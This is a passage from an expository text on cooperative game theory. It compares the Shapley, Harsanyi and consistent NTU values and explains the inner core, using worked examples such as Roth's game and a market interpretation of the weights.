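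De Clippel, Peters and Zank (2004) showed in *Axiomatizing the Harsanyi solution, the symmetric egalitarian solution and the consistent solution* that the theorem's validity also depends on the regularity conditions the games must meet. In his 1994 lecture, Hart requires every coalition's frontier to be smooth and non-level. The pairs' frontiers in Roth's game are neither, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that game.

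Scale covariance is the axiom that makes weights necessary. *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* (Samet 1985) drops it, changes the class of games, and obtains the egalitarian solution. This solution gives equal dividends in fixed units and doesn't have to maximize any weighted sum. It's simpler, but someone must first decide how to compare the players' utilities.

### The consistent value

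Maschler and Owen first defined their value for hyperplane games. In these games, each coalition can transfer utility among its members at fixed rates, which may differ between coalitions. The players arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes as much as possible while leaving the earlier players with what they already have. The value is the average of the players' payoffs over all orders. This average is feasible because the payoffs from every order lie on the whole group's frontier, which is flat.

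For other games, the method is to choose a point on each coalition's frontier and replace the frontier with a flat one that touches it there. Each coalition therefore has its own weights. The chosen points are a solution if they are also the values of the resulting hyperplane game. For two players, the method gives Nash's solution.

In Roth's game with p = 0.2, Nash's solution for {1, 3} is (0.2, 0.8), because no other agreement gives either player more. For {1, 2} it is (0.5, 0.5). With three players and equal weights for the whole group, each player's payoff is the average of three amounts: his payoffs in the two pairs he belongs to, and whatever is left for him when he arrives last. Since every pair already has a total of 1, nothing is left for the last player. The payoffs are

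- player 1: (0.5 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.233
- player 2: (0.5 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.233
- player 3: (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.533.

This is the same as choosing one of the three pairs at random with equal probability. For any p below 1/2, the payoffs are ((1 + 2p)/6, (1 + 2p)/6, 2(1 − p)/3). Player 3's payoff rises as p falls, so he gets more when he has less to offer a partner. Anyone who agrees with Roth would consider this worse than the result of Shapley's rule.

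The consistent value is named after a property of the Shapley value in TU games. Suppose some players take their payoffs and leave. Each coalition of the remaining players is now assigned what it could earn together with the departed players, minus what those players would receive in that larger coalition. Applying the Shapley value to this smaller game gives the remaining players the same payoffs as before. In the glove market, player 3 leaves with 1/6, so players 1 and 2 have 5/6 to share. Player 1 could still use player 3's glove by paying him half of the dollar they would earn as a pair, so player 1's fallback is 1/2, while player 2's is 0. Splitting the surplus of 1/3 equally gives them 2/3 and 1/6 again. The Maschler–Owen value meets a version of this condition in hyperplane games.

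Hart, in *On Prize Games*, introduces a simple model that leads to hyperplane games and gives axioms for the consistent value there. Yu (2021), in *Hyperplane games, prize games and NTU values*, points out that some hyperplane games have no lambda-transfer value. The coffee game shows why, if we allow negative payoffs. Without sugar, player 2 gains 2 for every 1 taken from player 1, so the pair's equally weighted sum has no maximum. Prize games avoid this by cutting off part of each hyperplane. Yu shows that the lambda-transfer value exists in monotonic prize games, and uses it to define a value for the corresponding hyperplane games.

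Hart (2004), in *A comparison of non-transferable utility values*, compares all three values in a single simple example. Roth's game and the coffee game, with payoffs of at least 0, give the following results:

| Game | Lambda-transfer value | Harsanyi value | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth, p = 0.01 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.497, 0.497, 0.007) | (0.170, 0.170, 0.660) |
| Roth, p = 0.2 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.433, 0.433, 0.133) | (0.233, 0.233, 0.533) |
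| Roth, p = 0.4 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.367, 0.367, 0.267) | (0.300, 0.300, 0.400) |
| Coffee | (0.500, 0.500, 0) | (0.444, 0.444, 0.111) | (0.417, 0.500, 0.083) |

In the coffee game, the consistent value gives the sugar owner something, as Harsanyi's does. It also gives player 2 more than player 1, because Nash's solution without sugar is (0.25, 0.5).

### How bargaining could lead to each value

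In the dispute over Roth's game, Harsanyi advised modeling the bargaining itself. Hart and Mas-Colell do this in *Bargaining and value* (1996). In their model, a randomly chosen player proposes an outcome. If everyone accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, there is a small chance that the proposer has to leave with nothing while the others carry on. Otherwise, everyone plays another round with a new randomly chosen proposer.

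As that chance approaches zero, the equilibrium outcome approaches the Shapley value in TU games, Nash's solution in pure bargaining games and the consistent value in NTU games. Hart and Mas-Colell also show that any variation of the procedure within a certain class must lead to the consistent value in NTU games if it leads to the Shapley value in TU games.

In Roth's game, player 3 does well under this procedure because any player may have to leave. If player 1 or player 2 leaves, player 3 gets 0.8 from the pair that remains. Players 1 and 2 would like to leave together, but the rules don't let them. In the earlier model, where pairs met at random and could refuse a deal without penalty, players 1 and 2 could wait for each other. The consistent value is therefore a reasonable prediction only if the players can't choose their partners so freely.

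Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell study bargaining with a finite number of rounds. The adjustment process they analyse always converges to the consistent value in TU games, hyperplane games and pure bargaining games. They also construct an NTU game in which the process can cycle and the equilibrium outcomes don't approach the consistent value, however many rounds there are.

Ju and Vidal-Puga's procedure supports the lambda-transfer value instead. The players take turns in random order. The first proposes a rule that specifies payoffs for every possible coalition. Each later player either joins the supporters of an existing rule or proposes a new one. A group can switch to the new rule if all its members agree. If everyone ends up supporting the same rule, they get the payoffs it specifies for the coalition of all players. Otherwise, they usually start again in a new random order, but there is some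 chance that talks end and each group gets only what its own rule specifies for it.

The expected payoffs approach a lambda-transfer value as the chance that talks end approaches zero. No player has to leave during the negotiations, which Ju and Vidal-Puga consider more realistic. The procedure gives a different result from Hart and Mas-Colell's in NTU games, so it must lie outside the class their theorem covers.

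The difference may arise because a group's rule covers both a final agreement and a breakdown. Members of a pair can accept a very unequal division after a breakdown if the final agreement compensates whoever would do badly. They would then want the breakdown payoffs with the largest weighted sum, as in the lambda-transfer game. This makes Shapley's imaginary transfers easier to defend, because the compensation comes from the whole group's agreement rather than from transfers within the pair. This defense is less persuasive if the players can't make such conditional promises.

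Ju and Vidal-Puga list finding a similar procedure for Harsanyi's value as an open question. This counts against using Harsanyi's value for prediction. An arbitrator doesn't need to believe that bargaining would produce her decision, so she may care more about how the rule treats each coalition.

### The work each rule requires

Shapley's rule requires one maximization per coalition, while Harsanyi's requires finding the largest dividend each coalition can give its members, starting with single players and working up to the whole group. This is often an easy search along a line, but Salamanca describes Harsanyi's value as less tractable than Shapley's and says that Shapley introduced his as a simplification.

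The existence conditions for Harsanyi's value are also stricter. Besides comprehensive sets and a non-level frontier for the whole group, the standard theorem that Salamanca cites requires V(N) to be the sum of a closed, bounded set and a convex cone. This last condition guarantees that the weights for which the weighted sum has a maximum form a closed, convex set. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst can apply the definition to a game that doesn't meet them, such as Roth's.

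The consistent value needs a separate set of weights for every coalition with at least two members. With ten players, there are 1,013 such coalitions, and the calculation for each depends on the results for the smaller coalitions it contains. In a hyperplane game the weights are already known, so only the averaging remains. In other games, a mistake about a pair affects the result for every larger coalition that contains that pair.

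### Equal weights with different outcomes

All three rules give weights of (1, 1, 1) for the whole group in Roth's game, but they give player 3 different payoffs. At p = 0.2, player 3 gets 0.133 under Harsanyi's rule, 0.333 under Shapley's and 0.533 under the consistent value. The same weights support all three outcomes because the frontier containing them is flat.

The disagreement appears in the weights if we curve the frontier. Suppose that the pairs have the same options as in Roth's game with p = 0.2, but all three players together can secure any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1. Keeping the weights of players 1 and 2 at 1 gives these solutions:

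| Rule | Weight on player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi value | 0.72 | (0.630, 0.630, 0.455) |
| Lambda-transfer value | 1.00 | (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) |
| Consistent value | 1.71 | (0.450, 0.450, 0.771) |

The calculation is the same as for the earlier ball game, except that the pairs' totals depend on the rule. With a weight of t on player 3, a pair that includes him has a total of 0.2 + 0.8t under Shapley's rule. Under Harsanyi's rule, the total is 0.4 for any t of at least 0.25. The consistent value uses the pair's payoffs of 0.2 and 0.8 separately because the pair has its own weights.

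The three rules do agree on the earlier ball game, where players 1 and 2 were the only pair that could gain anything. All three give weights of (1, 1, 0.5) and payoffs of (0.943, 0.943, 0.471). Because players 1 and 2 have equal weights, the outcome with the largest weighted sum for that pair is also the equal division and Nash's solution, so the three rules treat the pair the same way.

Conversely, one outcome can fit many weights. In Shafer's market, the Harsanyi value is (0.5, 0.5, 0) whether trader 3's weight is 1, 0.4 or any other positive number up to 1. Trader 3 gets nothing in each case, so the division of the goods gives no reason to prefer one of these weights. But using different weights in a later choice that affects trader 3 could lead to very different decisions.

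A decision-maker who takes only the weights from one of these rules can therefore lose the information that answers her question. To carry out the rule she chose, she also has to keep its payoffs, or use them to break ties between outcomes with the same weighted sum.

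## Testing weights against coalitions with the inner core

In Roth's game, players 1 and 2 can get 0.5 each as a pair. All three rules give them less, so they would block all three outcomes. To find weights that no group has reason to reject, one can keep Shapley's imaginary transfers but require the outcome to lie in the core of the lambda-transfer game rather than match its Shapley value. The outcomes that meet this requirement form the inner core.

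Formally, a payoff list x is in the inner core if it is in V(N) and there are positive weights λ such that, for every coalition S,

v(S) ≤ Σ λᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the members of S and v(S) is the largest weighted sum that S can secure by itself. For the group of all players, this means that x has the largest weighted sum in V(N), so it is efficient.

Cheng-Zhong Qin, who worked out much of the theory, compared the players to countries with different currencies. The weights set the exchange rates, and an outcome passes the test if no group of countries could do better on its own, even if its members could pay each other at those rates.

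The idea grew out of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's work on markets. *Competitive Outcomes and the Inner Core of NTU Market Games* (Brangewitz and Gamp, 2011) traces the history of that work. Shapley and Shubik studied the TU games that markets generate in 1969, and in 1975 they conjectured that the inner core is closely connected to market equilibrium. Qin proved the conjecture in 1993, and in 1994 he gave conditions under which the inner core isn't empty.

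Testing a particular outcome is easier than computing a lambda-transfer value, because x is fixed and only the weights are unknown. Each option u that a coalition S could choose gives one inequality,

Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ 0,

which is linear in the weights. Lotteries add no further inequalities. If every coalition has a finite list of options, a linear program can find suitable weights or show that there are none. Only the ratios matter, so the analyst can keep all the weights positive by requiring each to be at least 1. If the frontier of V(N) is smooth at x, there is even less to do: the normal gives the only possible weights, and the analyst just has to check each coalition's total.

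In the ball game, for example, the lambda-transfer value was (0.943, 0.943, 0.471), with weights (1, 1, 0.5). Players 1 and 2 have a weighted total of 1.886 at this outcome but could secure only 1.414 by themselves. The other pairs and the single players could secure nothing, so the value is in the inner core.

### Why the weights must be positive

Every outcome in the inner core is also in the core. If a coalition could give each of its members more than they get under an outcome x, it could also get a larger weighted sum of utilities than under x, so x would fail the test. An outcome also fails if a coalition could help some of its members without hurting the others.

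Both arguments need positive weights. Suppose two players can divide 10 between them and each could get 3 alone. With weights of 1 and 0, the division (10, 0) satisfies every inequality. Player 1 gets more than 3, and the weighted total of 10 is the largest possible. Player 2 would reject this division because he could get 3 alone, but his inequality is 0 ≤ 0, which holds however little he gets.

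Brangewitz and Gamp give Qin's reason for excluding zero weights. If a player's utility has a weight of zero, he can use the imaginary transfers in the lambda-transfer game to get any amount of it by himself. He can therefore improve on every outcome, so the game's core is empty.

### The inner core of Roth's game

At p = 0.2, the only core outcome is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Any lottery that gives another pair a chance leaves both player 1 and player 2 with less than 0.5, so they would block it. Player 3 can't break up their pair, because an agreement with either of them would give player 3 0.8 and his partner only 0.2.

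To see whether this outcome is also in the inner core, we can try weights of (1, 1, t):

| Coalition | Largest weighted sum it can secure | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 or player 2 alone | 0 | 0.5 | Always |
| Player 3 alone | 0 | 0 | Always |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | Always |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 0.2 + 0.8t | 0.5 | t ≤ 0.375 |
| All three | The larger of 1 and 0.2 + 0.8t | 1 | t ≤ 1 |

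The outcome therefore passes for any t above 0 and up to 0.375. Player 1 would lose 0.3 by switching partners, and player 3 would have 0.8 with which to compensate him. If each unit of player 3's utility converts to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 units of player 1's, the 0.8 exactly covers the loss. At any lower exchange rate, the compensation is too small.

The limit is lower when player 3 has more to offer. At p = 0.4, player 1 would lose only 0.1 by switching, and the limit is 0.167. At p = 0.01, the limit is 0.495. The weight only has to be low enough to make the imaginary bribe fail, so it does not measure how much player 3 contributes or matters.

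The lambda-transfer value, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), fails with any positive weights because players 1 and 2 would block it. With equal weights, every outcome fails, because each pair can get a total of 1, and satisfying all three pairs would take 1.5 when only 1 is available. All three values in the previous comparison came with equal weights, so the weights that suit those rules can't pass this test.

The test doesn't even determine the relative weights of players 1 and 2. Weights of (1, 5, 0.3) also pass, because player 3 can't offer either of them enough to gain their cooperation.

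### A core outcome that fails

The inner core can be smaller than the core. *An Axiomatization of the Inner Core Using Appropriate Reduced Games* (de Clippel, 2005) gives an example with three players. Together, they can secure any non-negative payoffs whose squares add up to at most 300. Players 1 and 2 can secure any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + 10x₂² ≤ 910. No other pair or single player can secure more than about 1.4 for any member.

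The outcome (10, 10, 10) is efficient. Players 1 and 2 can't both get more than 10 on their own, because even 10 each would require 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and their feasible set allows only 910. The outcome is therefore in the core.

The whole group's frontier is smooth, and its normal at (10, 10, 10) gives equal weights. With these weights, players 1 and 2 get a total of 20 from the proposal. By themselves they could choose (30, 1), for a total of 31, so the proposal isn't in the inner core. If player 1 could transfer 14 units of utility to player 2, they would get 16 and 15 instead of 10 each.

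He can't make that payment, just as player 3 can't share his earnings in Roth's game, but de Clippel shows that the pair can upset the proposal with a lottery instead. With probability 1/11, they act on their own and take (30, 1). With probability 10/11, they work with player 3 and give him the same 10 as before by choosing (8.89, 11, 10), which is feasible for all three. Player 1's expected payoff is then 10.81 and player 2's is 10.09, so both do better than under the proposal.

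The lottery works because, near (10, 10, 10), the whole group can shift utility from player 1 to player 2 almost one for one. This real change in what the group does replaces the imaginary payment. Player 2 does badly when the pair acts alone, but his small gain in all the other cases more than makes up for it.

Player 3 accepts whenever the others ask him, because he gets his usual 10. If they don't ask him, he gets at most 1.

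de Clippel (2003), in *Invariance with respect to Re-Evaluations of Coalitional Power*, derives the inner core from this kind of hiring. Suppose that the players are about to agree on x, and that any coalition may buy the cooperation of outsiders by paying them what x gives them. A reasonable agreement should still be reasonable after we recalculate what each coalition can get in this way. The core is the largest solution that satisfies this condition and gives nobody less than he could get alone. If coalitions may also draw lots to decide which outsiders to hire, the same two conditions characterize the inner core, provided that the sets V(S) are convex and smooth.

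The Shapley value fails the condition. Suppose player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and a pair sells for $6. The Shapley value gives player 1 $4 and each of the others $1. At those prices, player 1 could hire player 2 for $1 and keep $5. If we recalculate every coalition's total by letting it hire outsiders in this way, the new Shapley value gives player 1 about $4.33 instead of $4.

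### Blocking by lottery

That plan always included players 1 and 2, and the lottery only decided whether player 3 joined them. A more general plan can choose the entire coalition at random. Myerson's *Fictitious-Transfers in Cooperative Game Theory* (1990) discusses a new interpretation of the inner core, and his 1991 textbook describes a mediator who picks a coalition by lottery and invites its members to leave with him. *The Inner Core and the Strictly Inhibitive Set* (Qin, 1993) shows when the outcomes that resist such a mediator are the same as the inner core.

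A plan gives each coalition S a probability q(S) and a payoff list w(S) that S can secure. It blocks x if, for every player i,

Σ q(S)[wᵢ(S) − xᵢ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i, and if the sum is positive for at least one player. In other words, no player expects less than xᵢ when he receives an invitation, and at least one expects more. Players compare their payoffs only across the coalitions that include them, so what happens to someone whom the mediator doesn't invite has no effect on the calculation. The strictly inhibitive set consists of the outcomes in V(N) that no such plan blocks.

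Suppose that three players can divide a total of 3, and that someone proposes (1, 1, 1). A player alone gets 0. Each pair has one option, which favours one of its members:

| Pair | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0.5 | – |
| {2, 3} | – | 2 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | – | 2 |

No pair blocks the proposal, because one member would always end up with 0.5 instead of 1. The whole group can't give everyone more either, so (1, 1, 1) is in the core.

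Now a broker picks one of the three pairs with equal probability and privately invites its two members without telling them who their partner is. An invited player has an even chance of getting 2 or 0.5, so he expects 1.25. He accepts because this is more than 1.

For (1, 1, 1) to be in the inner core, the weights would have to satisfy one inequality for each pair:

- {1, 2}: λ₁ + λ₂ ≥ 2λ₁ + 0.5λ₂, so λ₁ is at most half of λ₂.
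- {2, 3}: λ₂ + λ₃ ≥ 2λ₂ + 0.5λ₃, so λ₂ is at most half of λ₃.
- {1, 3}: λ₁ + λ₃ ≥ 0.5λ₁ + 2λ₃, so λ₃ is at most half of λ₁.

Together, these inequalities require λ₁ to be at most λ₁/8, which is impossible because λ₁ is positive. The proposal is therefore in the core but not in the inner core. No other division is in the inner core either. The three players can freely divide a total of 3, so only equal weights are possible. With those weights, each pair has a total of 2.5, and satisfying all three pairs would take 3.75, more than the 3 available.

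Adding the three inequalities also shows the contradiction, because twice the sum of the weights would have to be at least two and a half times that sum. Counting each inequality equally in this addition corresponds to giving each pair the same probability in the broker's lottery.

The same addition shows why no plan can block an outcome in the inner core of any game. If x passes the test with weights λ, then for every coalition S, the weighted sum of w(S) is no larger than the weighted sum that x gives its members. Multiplying by q(S) and adding over all coalitions gives

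Σ λᵢ · (player i's sum in the definition of a plan) ≤ 0,

where the sum now runs over all players. But if the plan blocked x, none of the players' sums would be negative and at least one would be positive. With positive weights, the total would then be above 0.

The converse holds when every coalition can choose from a finite list of options or any lottery over them. If no positive weights satisfy the inequalities, a standard theorem about linear inequalities lets us combine them into a contradiction, as we did with the three pairs. The multipliers in that combination, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities of a plan that blocks x. An analyst who runs the test as a linear program therefore finds either the weights or a lottery that a broker could use to block x.

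With curved frontiers, the two sets can differ slightly. Suppose two players each get 0 alone and can together secure any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. No plan blocks (1, 0), because player 1 can never get more than 1, and he gets 1 only if player 2 gets nothing. But (1, 0) isn't in the inner core. Close to (1, 0), giving player 2 a little barely reduces player 1's payoff, so with any positive weight on player 2, some other outcome has a higher weighted sum of payoffs.

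*The inner core and the strictly inhibitive set* excludes this case with a condition on the normals. An outcome x that no plan blocks must be in the inner core if the sets V(S) are convex and the frontier of V(N) at x allows only positive weights. The frontier at (1, 0) doesn't meet this condition.

Another approach is to allow several tiers of weights, with a second list breaking any ties left by the first. Counting only player 1's utility and using player 2's to break ties does select (1, 0). *Two remarks on the Inner Core* (de Clippel and Minelli, 2005) uses tiered weights of this kind to characterize Myerson's definition of the inner core.

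### When a broker could do this

Before the draw, all three players would vote against hiring the broker to carry out his plan for the three pairs. Each player has a one-third chance of getting no invitation and ending up with 0, so his expected payoff is two-thirds of 1.25, or 0.833. The plan works only if the broker approaches them after the draw, when an invited player has already avoided getting 0.

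He also has to keep the pair's membership secret. If player 1 learns his partner is player 3, he knows he will get 0.5 and refuses. In every pair, one member would refuse for this reason. Even partial information can make the plan fail, because player 1 should accept only if he thinks the chance that his partner is player 2 is more than one in three.

The lottery doesn't have to be even. The plan still works if the broker picks {1, 2} with probability 0.5, {2, 3} with probability 0.3 and {1, 3} with probability 0.2. Player 2 has the worst odds, and he still expects about 1.06 if he is invited. But the players need to trust the odds the broker announces, and the broker may have a favourite.

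Once the players learn who is in the pair, the one due to get 0.5 will want to go back to (1, 1, 1). The agreement must therefore prevent him from withdrawing, through an enforceable contract or a large enough deposit. The same problem arises in de Clippel's example, where player 2 gets only 1 if the lottery results in the pair acting alone.

Few real negotiations meet all these conditions. A merger adviser may approach companies in confidence, but the companies normally learn each other's names before they sign anything, and one of them would then refuse. A platform that assigns contractors to joint projects would fit better if the contractors had agreed to accept any assignment and faced a penalty for leaving.

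Larger groups make such plans easier to carry out. With two players of each kind, three different pairs could form at once and include everyone. One player of each kind would get 2 and the other 0.5, so drawing lots for the roles would give everyone an expected payoff of 1.25. The players could agree to this before the draw with no need for secrecy, but they would still have to accept the result. People who meet many different partners over time may be in a similar position, and *The inner core and the strictly inhibitive set* also characterizes its set in terms of a dynamic matching process.

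When players have private information, a mediator has to consider what they know and what they will reveal. *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information* (Myerson, 2007) extends the core to this case and again lets the mediator choose the blocking coalition at random. Myerson finds that preventing a coalition from blocking may require offering severance payments.

If three people are negotiating face to face, and nobody could enforce a contract with an unknown partner, (1, 1, 1) is probably safe even though it fails the test. Someone who only needs a stable outcome can then rely on the ordinary core. She can still get equal weights from the frontier at (1, 1, 1), but they don't show that the outcome is stable, because they give every pair a total of 2.5 when its members receive only 2. She has to check for blocking directly, using what each pair can actually secure.

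## When coalition-proof weights exist and how far they narrow the choice

In the game where a broker invited random pairs, no division passed the test under any positive weights. To find out whether a game has suitable weights, we need to compare what smaller coalitions can secure with what all the players can secure together.

Brangewitz and Gamp explain the standard definition of a balanced game by supposing that each player has one unit of time to split among the coalitions he belongs to. A coalition operates only while all its members are present, so they must all give it the same amount of time. If it operates half the time, its members get half the payoffs they would get there full time. A game is balanced if all the players together can match the payoffs from any such schedule.

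If each pair in the broker's game operates half the time, each player spends half his time in a pair that gives him 2 and half in a pair that gives him 0.5, so he averages 1.25. All three together have only 3 to divide, an average of 1 each, so the game isn't balanced.

For TU games, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently proved that the core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. If an NTU game is balanced, its lambda-transfer game is balanced for every set of weights and therefore has a non-empty core. But the outcomes in these cores may require transfers the players can't make, so we still need to find positive weights for which at least one core outcome is feasible.

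Qin (1994), in *The Inner Core of an n-Person Game*, showed that such weights exist if the game is balanced with slack, meaning that all the players together can give everyone strictly more than any schedule that uses only smaller coalitions does. He also assumed that V(N) is convex and that each coalition's options, apart from throwing utility away, form a closed, bounded set.

A variant of the ball game shows where the condition begins to fail. As before, all three players together can secure any non-negative payoffs whose squares add up to at most 2, but now every pair, not only {1, 2}, can secure those whose squares add up to at most r². If each pair operates half the time and shares equally, each player gets r/√2. If all three work together and share equally, each gets at most √(2/3), or about 0.816. Every other schedule is easier to match, so the game is balanced with slack if r is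 below 2/√3, or about 1.155.

Above that limit, the inner core is empty. At exactly 1.155 there is no slack, but (0.816, 0.816, 0.816) is still in the inner core with equal weights. Qin's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

### A balanced game with no suitable weights

Slack matters because a balanced game can have an empty inner core. Suppose a hall's owner has a utility of 1 whenever anyone uses it, and each of two clubs wants as much of the week as possible. Either club alone has enough volunteers to open the hall for 60% of the week, and together they can open it all week. The owner and either club can therefore secure 1 and 0.6, respectively. All three together can give the owner 1 and the clubs any shares that add up to at most 1.

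This game is balanced, because schedules that use only smaller coalitions give the clubs at most 0.6 between them. But the owner never gets more than 1, so with positive weights, each club needs at least 0.6 to satisfy the inequality for its pair with the owner. Together the clubs would need at least 1.2, but only 1 is available to them.

The ordinary core does contain (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the owner gains nothing by leaving with one club.

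The difficulty arises because the clubs can't offer the owner anything once he has 1. If they could pay him rent that raised his utility by as much as it lowered theirs, (1.2, 0.4, 0.4) would pass with equal weights. In general, a balanced game doesn't need slack if only positive weights support its efficient outcomes. This condition only has to hold for the outcomes that give each player at least what he could get alone.

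### Roth's game when all three players are alike

Roth's game isn't balanced for any p. If each pair operates half the time, players 1 and 2 each get (1/2 + p)/2 and player 3 gets 1 − p. These payoffs add up to 1.5, but all three players together can secure a total of only 1. The inner core is still nonempty when p is below 1/2, because it requires only one set of weights to produce a TU game with a nonempty core, while balancedness requires every set to do so.

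With weights of (1, 1, t), the outcome (0.5, 0.5, 0) passes if p + (1 − p)t ≤ 1/2. The highest possible weight on player 3 is therefore

(1/2 − p)/(1 − p).

This is 0.091 when p is 0.45 and 0.020 when p is 0.49. At p = 1/2 it reaches zero, and the inner core is empty. The ordinary core then contains three outcomes. In each, two players get 0.5 apiece and the third gets nothing. The third player can offer one of them 0.5, but that only matches what that player already has.

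When p is 0.49, player 3 is in almost the same position as the others, but his utility can count for at most about a fiftieth as much as theirs.

Other existence theorems also use transfer rates but guarantee less than an inner-core outcome. Bonnisseau and Iehlé, in *Payoff-dependent balancedness and cores*, let the rates vary with the payoffs. They show that a game meeting their version of balancedness has an outcome in the ordinary core that also satisfies an equilibrium condition on the rates. Iehlé (2004), in *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*, explains that a game meets this version of balancedness exactly when its core is non-empty. Roth's game meets it even at p = 1/2, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that coalition-proof weights exist.

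Iehlé considers the inner core's requirements very strong and proves that a "weak inner core" is non-empty under certain conditions. Outcomes in the weak inner core must be in the ordinary core and maximize the whole group's weighted sum at an admissible set of rates. The weighted-sum requirement doesn't apply to smaller coalitions. If the admissible rates include the normals to the whole group's frontier, and V(N) is convex, every core outcome qualifies, including (10, 10, 10) in de Clippel's example, which the inner core excludes.

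### Weights as prices

Shapley and Shubik's conjecture about markets gives the weights a more concrete meaning. A market game is an NTU game that describes what each group of traders could achieve in some market. Qin (1993) proved in *A conjecture of Shapley and Shubik on competitive outcomes in the cores* that every market game can be represented by a market in which the set of payoffs from trading at equilibrium prices, called competitive payoffs, is exactly the game's inner core.

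The market he used, called the induced market, implements the time-sharing picture. Each player owns one unit of his own time and wants only his own personal good. For every payoff list u that coalition S can secure, a production process uses one unit of each member's time to make uᵢ units of each member i's good. Anyone can run any process at any scale.

Suppose x is in the inner core with weights λ. Let the price of player i's good be λᵢ per unit and the price of his time be λᵢxᵢ. He can then sell his time and buy exactly xᵢ units of his good. A process for coalition S earns Σ λᵢuᵢ and costs Σ λᵢxᵢ, so the inner core's inequalities mean that no process makes a profit. The process that produces x for the whole group breaks even, and the market is in equilibrium.

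In the original ball game, the lambda-transfer value gives prices of 1, 1 and 0.5 for the three goods, and 0.943, 0.943 and 0.236 for the players' time. By themselves, players 1 and 2 would have to pay 1.886 for their time but could produce goods worth at most 1.414. The whole group can produce goods worth 2.121, which equals the cost of its time.

The ratio of two people's weights is therefore an exchange rate between their utilities. In an ordinary exchange economy, these rates partly reflect wealth. Brangewitz and Gamp adapt a result from de Clippel and Minelli to show that competitive payoffs belong to the inner core if utility functions are concave and every trader owns something of value.

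To see why, let μᵢ be how much an extra $1 of income would raise trader i's utility, and set λᵢ = 1/μᵢ. Because utility is concave, a bundle that costs $1 more than the trader's budget can raise his weighted utility by at most 1. Members of a coalition who trade only with each other can't spend more in total than their goods are worth. If some members get more expensive bundles, others must get cheaper ones, so the coalition's weighted sum of utilities can't rise. Economies with continuous, concave utility functions that increase with every good have a competitive equilibrium, so their inner cores are non-empty.

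Now suppose two traders have the same utility function, √x + √y. The first owns 10 units of x and 6 of y, and the second owns 4 units of y. Both goods have the same price in equilibrium, so the first trader can afford 8 units of each and the second can afford 2 of each. An extra unit of income raises the first trader's utility half as much as it raises the second's, so the first trader's weight is twice as large. Since their tastes are identical, he counts for more only because he owns four times as much.

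This is reasonable if the weights are meant to reproduce what the traders would agree to given their property. An arbitrator who thinks each person's welfare should count equally would have no reason to use these weights.

The sets V(S) don't determine these prices either. Qin also proved that for any single outcome in a market game's inner core, some market gives every coalition the same options but has that outcome as its only competitive payoff list. Brangewitz and Gamp extend this to closed subsets of the inner core that meet two conditions. Each outcome in the subset must be the only one that maximizes the weighted sum for some set of weights, and these weights must all stay above a fixed positive limit. In a two-player game with a smooth, curved frontier, the result holds for any closed subset of the inner core.

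They conclude that "almost everything is possible". An analyst who knows only what each coalition can secure therefore can't claim that her weights are the ones a market would set. She would also need to know the actual goods, endowments and preferences.

### How many outcomes pass

In the original ball game, the weights that support an efficient outcome x are proportional to its payoffs. With weights equal to x, players 1 and 2 get a weighted total of x₁² + x₂², and could secure √(x₁² + x₂²) on their own. The outcome passes the test for this pair if x₁² + x₂² is at least 1. Since the three squared payoffs add up to 2, x₃ must then be at most 1. Every other coalition short of all three players can secure only 0.

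The inner core therefore contains every efficient outcome with positive payoffs and x₃ ≤ 1, which is about 71% of the frontier by area in these units. If players 1 and 2 have equal weights, the relative weight on player 3 can be any positive number up to 1.41. At the lambda-transfer value, it is 0.5. The weights on players 1 and 2 can also differ by a factor of ten.

In pure bargaining, only the disagreement payoffs and the need for positive weights limit the choice. On the frontier x₂ = 1 − x₁², with both players getting 0 if they disagree, the ratio of player 1's weight to player 2's can be any number above 0 and up to 2. Nash's solution gives a ratio of 1.155. If player 1 could get 0.5 without an agreement, the inner core would narrow the range to between 1 and 2, and Nash's solution would give 1.535.

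The range shrinks when coalitions on every side have strong alternatives. In the variant where each pair can secure payoffs whose squares add up to r², these are the weights on player 3 that pass when players 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1:

| r | Weights on player 3 that pass |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Above 0, up to 1.41 |
| 1.05 | 0.48 to 1.28 |
| 1.10 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| 1.15 | 0.98 to 1.01 |
| 1.20 | None |

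Here the test nearly determines the weights only when the game is close to having no suitable weights. The original ball game had no positive lower limit on player 3's weight because he gained nothing from forming a pair. When pairing gives him good alternatives, he and a partner can reject a weight that is too low.

Large markets are an exception, because the inner core can be small there without being close to empty. Hart notes that the core of a perfectly competitive economy is the set of competitive allocations. The inner core is part of the core, so if it contains these allocations, it can't contain anything else. When a trader has many close substitutes, the others can replace him if he asks for too much, and he can find other partners if they offer too little. Members of a family, a committee or a small partnership rarely have so many substitutes.

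### Using the inner core to check a value

Since the inner core often leaves a wide choice, a decision-maker can compute the lambda-transfer value first and then check whether it is in the inner core. It is if all the value's weights are positive and the lambda-transfer game at those weights is convex, meaning that a player's contribution never falls when the coalition he joins gets larger.

To see why, take any coalition S and any order in which the players arrive. When a member of S arrives, he adds at least as much as he would have added to just the members of S who were already there. The members' contributions therefore add up to at least v(S). This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

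In the original ball game, with weights of (1, 1, 0.5), the contributions are:

| Player | Added to nobody | Added to one other player | Added to both other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1.414 to player 2, 0 to player 3 | 2.121 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1.414 to player 1, 0 to player 3 | 2.121 |
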